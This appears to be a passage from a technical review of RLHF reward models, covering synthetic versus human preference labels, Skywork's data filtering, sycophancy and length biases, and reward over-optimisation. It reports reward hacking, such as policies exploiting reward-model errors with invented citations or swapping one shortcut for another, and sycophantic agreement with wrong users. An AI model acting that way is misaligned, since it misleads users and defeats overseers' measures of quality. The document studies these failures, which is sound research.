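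On general requests, 92% of the judge's votes matched the majority, which shows that it was fairly consistent but not that it was correct. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task to check the separate model that evaluated their results. On general requests, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another.

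Average agreement can hide specific weaknesses, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model insert errors into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Another model then tried to repair each answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. In 205 cases, a strong model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. A still stronger model compared the two versions of these answers and preferred the corrected one 54.6% of the time. With real users' feedback, the figure was 34%. The remaining cases include ties as well as preferences for the worse answer. The 34% is also less reliable, because another language model decided which answers had fixed the problem, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

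A further test, in which the strong model itself judged a weaker model's repairs, suggests why this happens. The strong model chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. So models tend to miss the same errors when judging as when writing. This may also help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on user feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one, though that is a guess.

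### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They first trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them further with DPO. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

On general requests, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset at each budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and adding more sometimes lowered performance. One model's win rate against reference answers fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The human dataset HelpSteer3 became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. For one model, $13,000 of human data gave a win rate of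 59%, compared with 72% for the best synthetic run.

This is good evidence that synthetic data is the better thing to buy first for small models. It is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the human and synthetic datasets also had different prompts and answers. A language model also judged the outcome, and its biases may overlap with those of the model that labelled the synthetic data. The $1.30 price comes from one earlier project and may well be too low for HelpSteer3, which needed several judgements per pair. A higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data.

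Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. In the summary example, spending 95% to 99% of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data gave win rates of 52% to 56%, worse than either alone. But this test only combined both kinds in one training set. Skywork had already tried a more targeted method, using a small number of human labels to correct a much larger number of synthetic ones.

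### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

In July 2025, Skywork released its second generation of reward models and described SynPref-40M, the dataset behind them. The team collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models. The team removed duplicates and pairs whose prompts overlapped with benchmark questions.

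The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. The team then repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Annotators verify some of the labels. They can use search engines and language models, but they must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models and tests it on the human-verified ones.
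3. A program fetches new pairs that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. It fetches eight for each mistake. For a correct prediction, it fetches 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the verified choice. That means four pairs if p is 0.6 and one if p is 0.9.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combines their votes.

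The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on the human-verified labels. When the first-stage model disagreed with a pair's original label, language models judged the pair again. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with the model trained on verified labels and with either the first-stage model or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs. The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and putting them back.

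### Did quality or quantity make the difference?

In Skywork's test on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Initial score | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
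| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered datasets were smaller than the unfiltered one but produced better models, so the gain can't have come from quantity. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data did help once it was filtered, and the largest gains came when the second stage added millions of filtered pairs.

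Human annotators improved the reward model more when they had more information and better tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. Adding written descriptions of each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. Filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

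These scores may somewhat overstate the method's benefits. Liu and colleagues suspect that clean data helps partly because benchmark pairs, like the cleaned data, tend to have a clear winner. However, policies trained against the new reward models also did better on four chat benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 52.3, compared with 49.0 when trained against the best of Skywork's earlier reward models.

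### Which errors does the filter remove?

Letting reward models choose the data for the next reward model is circular. Skywork checked for problems by having people review samples of the labels that different filters had kept or reversed.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
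| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

The final filter was much better than the older models, but people still disagreed with 14% of the labels it kept. At the same rate, they would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels on all 26 million pairs, although some of those disagreements would reflect differences of opinion rather than errors.

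The table also helps explain an apparent conflict with another study. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. On every dataset, the highest average reward came from removing pairs when most of a committee of six public reward models disagreed with the label. Reversing those labels instead usually gave worse results, and on one safety dataset the average reward fell to 3.2, compared with 6.3 without cleaning. But Skywork gained from reversing labels. One likely reason is that its filter was right more often, since people agreed with 92% of its reversals but only 60% of those proposed by the older models. Many of the pairs that Yeh and Li's committee rejected also had vague prompts and poor answers, so they would have been of little use with either label.

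Yeh and Li had no true labels to compare with, so they could not tell how many good pairs the committee removed. They measured success partly with another reward model, which may have had faults similar to the committee's. Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) has the same problem. It reports that an independent reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most categories of open preference data. The paper filters the data by reward, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label or the reward model was wrong.

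A filter of this kind is good at removing isolated mistakes. If an annotator clicks the wrong button, a reward model trained on many other pairs will probably contradict the label. The filter is much worse at removing mistakes that follow a pattern, because the reward model may have learned the pattern too. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which the answers are equally good, and 550 of the labels favour the longer one. If the filter's reward models have learned this slight preference and always score the longer answer higher, the filter will keep those 550 pairs and discard the other 450, raising the share of labels that favour the longer answer from 55% to 100%. Reversing the 450 labels instead of discarding them would produce the same share, but with 450 more examples of the error.

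Human-verified labels can break this cycle if they include enough such cases and annotators label them correctly. The reward model then fails on the verified pairs, and the first stage searches for similar ones. This probably worked for length and formatting. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the wrong answer looks better, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for the previous best open model overall.

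Verified labels can't reveal mistakes that the annotators also make, or mistakes that don't occur in the pairs they check. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the method offers the least protection on the pairs that are hardest to judge. They also used language models for help, which makes shared errors more likely.

Skywork also found that language models guided by human examples matched its verified labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without language-model tools. But people using language models had produced the verified labels, so the comparison favours labels made in a similar way and doesn't show that guided models are better judges than people.

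### When disagreement is not an error

Labellers disagree because they make mistakes and because they want different things, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That would happen if every pair had a right answer and each labeller independently got it wrong 16% of the time, since the probability that two labellers are both right or both wrong is then 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. It would also happen if nobody made mistakes but, for each pair, 16% of people sincerely preferred the less popular answer.

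Whether some labellers are careless or simply hold a different opinion, a reward model can match at most 84% of individual labels. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish the two cases, since careless labellers would often change their answers and people with a different opinion mostly wouldn't.

The usual remedies for labelling mistakes also remove opinions. With three labellers per pair, taking the majority reduces the share of minority labels from 16% to about 7%. Keeping only unanimous pairs reduces it to 0.7% but discards 40% of the data. This is an excellent result if the minority labels were mistakes, but if they were opinions, the views of about a sixth of the population have almost vanished from the training data. Keeping only unanimous pairs would also increase the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the answers from 1.7 to 5.0, so the reward model would treat a common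 difference in taste as a near-certainty.

Much of the disagreement between annotators seems to come from differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, they judged that more than 75% involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous request. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are uncertain because the researchers agreed only moderately when assigning causes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or different values, and that the way developers combine labels determines which interpretations reach the model.

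A reward model still has to score disputed kinds of answers during policy training, so discarding disputed pairs from its training data doesn't make it neutral about them. Standard reward models give the two answers in a disputed pair nearly as large a score gap as those in an agreed pair. In one model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they strongly disagreed. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem, because a single score still averages over people who want different things. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each answer was better at identifying which pairs people would dispute.

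Filtering labels by agreement disadvantages people who often disagree with the majority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites findings that models predict minority annotators' choices poorly even when they predict the majority's well. Skywork acknowledges that its strict labelling rules may fail to capture minority preferences. To build a reward model for a particular cultural group, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains only on the pairs where a general reward model disagrees with the group's labels, typically a third to a half of the data. Skywork's filter would treat many of these pairs as errors.

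## What do reward models learn that nobody intended?

A preference label records which answer was preferred, but not why. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a reward model can predict the labels partly by rewarding length. More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* shows, for a simplified class of language models, that standard preference training picks up irrelevant features even from unlimited data. This can happen because preferred answers have more of the feature on average, or because the feature tends to accompany something that does make answers better.

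The best-documented unintended preferences are for length, formatting, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Reward models also keep some preferences that no labeller supplied, which come from the language models they were built from.

### The paired-edit test

Long answers often score higher than short ones, but they may also be better. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a correct answer, none to a wrong one, and an extra 0.5 to any long answer. Among 50 long answers 40 are correct, and among 50 short answers 20 are. The long answers average 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 and the short ones 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, a gap of 1.3 points. Padding a short correct answer without adding information raises its score from 2.0 to 2.5, so length itself accounts for 0.5 of the gap. The other 0.8 arises because the long answers are correct more often.

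In a paired-edit test, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and record the change in score. Keeping the rest the same is hard because a language model usually does the editing and may also fix mistakes or smooth the style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both.

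One study tested four reward models, and three general-purpose language models acting as judges, on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Human judgements are needed because editing an answer to add a feature shows only whether the feature affects the score, not whether it should. The models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

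### Length and formatting

The models in this test chose the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time. The labels are probably part of the reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of the human labels in two large datasets. Some of the preference for length may be justified, since longer answers can contain more useful information.

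Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some of the resulting models can favor short answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between wrong and correct answers to school mathematics questions. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the correct ones averaged either 171 or 477. The oldest reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was long, so a short wrong answer could beat it. The direction of the bias depends on the task. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same open-ended prompt, scores from the three Skywork models in the group still rose slightly with length (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13).

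The preference for formatting is stronger. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time.

The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that training exaggerated the labellers' taste. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced the 65.5% exactly would give lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. The paired-edit test counts only which version scores higher, so the list would win every time. A mild tendency in the labels can therefore become nearly a fixed rule in the rankings without any error in training. Policy training can then make the policy write lists habitually. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds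 of a list over an equally good paragraph by about 600.

People in the test also usually preferred the lists, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs on only about 15% of these pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. Formatting is therefore a weaker example of reward models departing from human preferences than vagueness or jargon, where the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs.

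### Agreement with the user

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so there was no good reason for its choice to change when the suggestion was wrong.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a correct user |
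|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% | more than 99% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The last of these is the model Amazon used for Rufus-Air. All three Skywork models came from the same training pipeline, yet they agree with wrong users from 24% to 43% of the time. The labels can't explain that difference, so the base model, including its size, must matter too.

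Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to the preference labels. For each question in which the user stated a false belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

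According to their theory, if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the labellers' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Labellers can choose agreement most of the time even when this average is negative. Suppose they compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth, which is outrageous, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, an average of −0.09, so the correction scores slightly higher than the average agreeing answer. Strong optimisation would still favour agreement, because nine of the agreeing answers each score higher than the correction.

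Biased labels are enough to cause the problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that planting sycophantic phrases in part of HelpSteer3 made a standard reward model less accurate when a wrong answer was flattering. It is less clear how biased ordinary human labels are. In the paired-edit test, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. The language-model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

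Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by AI models. The judges' results suggest that these alternatives also risk rewarding answers for simply agreeing with the user, a particular concern because language models already supply most preference labels. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, as chatbot users do when they give feedback. This seems plausible, since those users are more likely to share the mistaken belief, but the paper doesn't test it.

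### Confident tone

To test whether reward models prefer confident answers, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers. The models' accuracy in choosing these over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A reward model can reasonably score a hedged correct answer below a plain one, but should still score it above a wrong answer.

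The labels are a likely source here too. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to penalise uncertainty even when it is justified.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build reward models from language models already trained on vast amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much that earlier training still affects the rewards. They started with exhaustive token search, a method they had introduced in 2025. The researchers pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results.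 Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the one-token answers that the model scores highest and lowest.

In the 2025 work, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only the words in two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary covers agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships (love, family, friendship).

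On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect the words' meaning and not just their frequency. The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

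Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, an average of 3.67 concerned communion and 2.33 agency, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. The other dictionary, which covers five moral values, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both the best and the worst thing, which is hard to interpret as a value.

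The same split between agency and communion appears in the original language models, before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat versions of Llama and Gemma directly, by treating the difference between them as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, the word's score is

½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. In a comparison of small versions of the two models across 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

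### How much preference data does it take to shrink the gap?

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing before it closed.

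They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and narrowing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs or more. That is more than the 82,000 pairs NVIDIA used for its Nemotron-Cascade reward model. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two existing public models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model. These experiments don't show whether the 26 million pairs behind Skywork's newer models would be enough.

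This is strong evidence that the base model affects the reward, because little else differed between the trained models. It is much weaker evidence about the long answers that reward models usually score. A reward model may rank "freedom" above "love" as a complete answer, but its score for 300 words of career advice may depend little on either word. One-word answers are also unlike most of the data reward models are trained on. Searching every longer answer isn't feasible, since 85,517 tokens make about 7.3 billion two-token answers. The 2025 study found similar patterns using an approximate search for answers of up to nine tokens, which are still much shorter than a paragraph.

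The researchers didn't train policies against their reward models either, so the effect on a chatbot's advice is still an inference. It would help to run a paired-edit test that shifts the emphasis of a long answer about a career decision from independence to family and compares the change in score across base models.

### Correcting one shortcut at a time

The most direct way to correct for length is to balance the data by selecting or reweighting pairs so that the longer answer no longer wins more often. In one test that Lamparth and colleagues review, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so length may have accounted for most of the original model's advantage over guessing. Another team measured a loss of only 3.2 points with the same method and dataset. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference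 Optimization* proposes adding tied pairs, which many developers discard. A tie between a long answer and a short one shows that the difference in length didn't matter.

A length penalty subtracts points from long answers without changing the data. Developers can subtract a fixed amount per token, or fit a curve to the relationship between length and score and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published version of the curve method on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the models. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the second result matters more for them.

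Another approach is to give the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training pushes one head to track length and the other to avoid tracking it, and developers then discard the length head. In the original study, this nearly eliminated the reward's correlation with length and largely preserved accuracy. But people sometimes want a long answer, and on prompts where annotators favoured the longer one, both this method and data balancing more than doubled the failure rate. A later version keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. In a single run, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy to an uncorrected one 37% of the time and the uncorrected one 28% of the time.

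Counterfactual pairs can target features other than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers, had a language model add a fault such as jargon, and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen answer. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued either feature before this training and undervalued both afterward. The pairs also don't isolate the added fault, since the rejected answer was already worse without it.

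Some corrections work on a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues average its internal states separately for answers with and without a feature, find the direction in which the two averages differ, and remove the component along that direction before computing the score. For the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark barely changed. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. Agreement seems too hard to separate from information the reward model needs.

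### When one shortcut replaces another

After one shortcut is successfully corrected, the policy can exploit any others in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training 3-billion-parameter Llama policies against a Skywork reward model, four at each penalty of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. The table shows the averages for the policies trained with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

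| Measure | No charge | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Without it, confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at about the level of the untrained policy, so ordinary RLHF wasn't the cause.

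Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy replaced length with confidence as a way to earn reward. That fits the evidence that reward models penalise hedging, which also makes answers longer. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't measure whether the more confident answers earned higher rewards. The fall in accuracy also varied considerably between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for final accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do unnoticed damage, but weaker evidence that the policy turned to confidence instead.

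Other corrections may have similar effects that nobody has looked for. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models or preference training, and none had measured enough other features of the trained policy's answers to rule out a new shortcut. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together, in policies built from at least two base models.

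## Why does harder optimisation against a reward model eventually make answers worse?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Best-of-N sampling and policy training both favour high scores, so they favour overestimated answers as well as good ones. As selection gets stricter, the reward model overestimates the selected answers by more. This would happen even if the reward model had no bias towards length, lists or confidence, as long as its scores contained some error.

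### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, which follows the same curve and is unrelated to quality. If the policy writes 16 answers, the highest score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is true quality and 1.25 is error. With a perfect reward model, the top-scoring answer would have an average quality of 1.77.

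Random error of this kind makes selection less effective, but it doesn't make answers worse. Sampling more answers keeps raising the true quality of the selected answer, though only half as fast as its score. Quality declines only if there is another problem, such as a kind of answer that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, perhaps an invented citation, that earns a score of 8 although the answer's true quality is −3.

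| Answers sampled | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with the trick | Quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −1.05 |

With 16 samples, the trick appears 1.6% of the time, so a developer would hardly notice it. With 1,000 samples, it appears 63% of the time, and whenever it appears, the answer that uses it scores highest and is selected. A developer can't detect the problem from the score, because the trick raises it.

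### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

To observe this decline, researchers must measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

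They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, a formula gives it directly:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-N makes that answer N · u^(N−1) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives the formula. For N = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.84 nats. For N = 1,000 it is 5.91 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula is, strictly speaking, an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, choosing among 16 copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

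Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple curves described the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. In both curves, a describes the initial improvement and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so raising a/b from 3 to 4 lets the policy move 2.7 times as far before quality starts to fall.

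The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. This successful prediction is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, as with the trick in the example. They attribute the gap between a and the initial slope of the proxy score to random error. This reading is sensible, but they didn't test the two causes separately.

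### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, so the policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, the value of *a* hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger model mainly delayed the decline and made it gentler.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve it. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

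In the experiment, the gold scores of a 6-billion-parameter policy and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both far less capable than current models, and they warn that the trends may break down for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

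Divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. PPO diverged far more than best-of-N for the same improvement, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one and some of the movement is unrelated to reward. A limit of 10 nats is therefore very loose for best-of-N but may be tight for PPO. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

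Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

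The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that its gold model is a network much like the proxies. It may therefore share some of their errors, and a fall in its score shows only that the policy has moved away from what the gold model rewards. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Both problems probably make over-optimisation look milder than it is with human labels.

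### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the policy's divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More optimisation therefore helps only up to about log M nats, which is as much as the data can support.

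They prove this in a simple model. There is a fixed pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer suitable with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons however it likes. Its average gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

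One of the two limits in the proof comes from the divergence, K. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory limits t times the average gain to at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (reward − mean)) under the reference policy. If the reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the smallest value of this bound over t is σ√(2K).

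The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers. The data gives the policy no information about the rest, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. At most 2pM of the included answers are suitable on average, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as about σ√(2 ln n), and a calculation like the earlier one then gives the term with M.

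If p = 1, the ceiling is about 5.16 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 5.59 with 3 million, so ten times as much data raises it by 8%. To reach the higher ceiling, the policy must also be allowed to move further, to 15.6 nats rather than about 13.3. Doubling the original ceiling would take more than 10²² comparisons. By the same formula, going from the 82,000 pairs behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade reward model to Skywork's 26 million would raise the ceiling by 22%.

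These figures are bounds in a simplified model, not forecasts for a chatbot. In the model, learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas developers train reward models to generalise to new answers. The number p represents some of this generalisation, but nobody has measured p. The upper bound also leaves out label accuracy, which made a large difference in Skywork's experiments, and it shows only that further optimisation stops helping, not that it makes answers worse.

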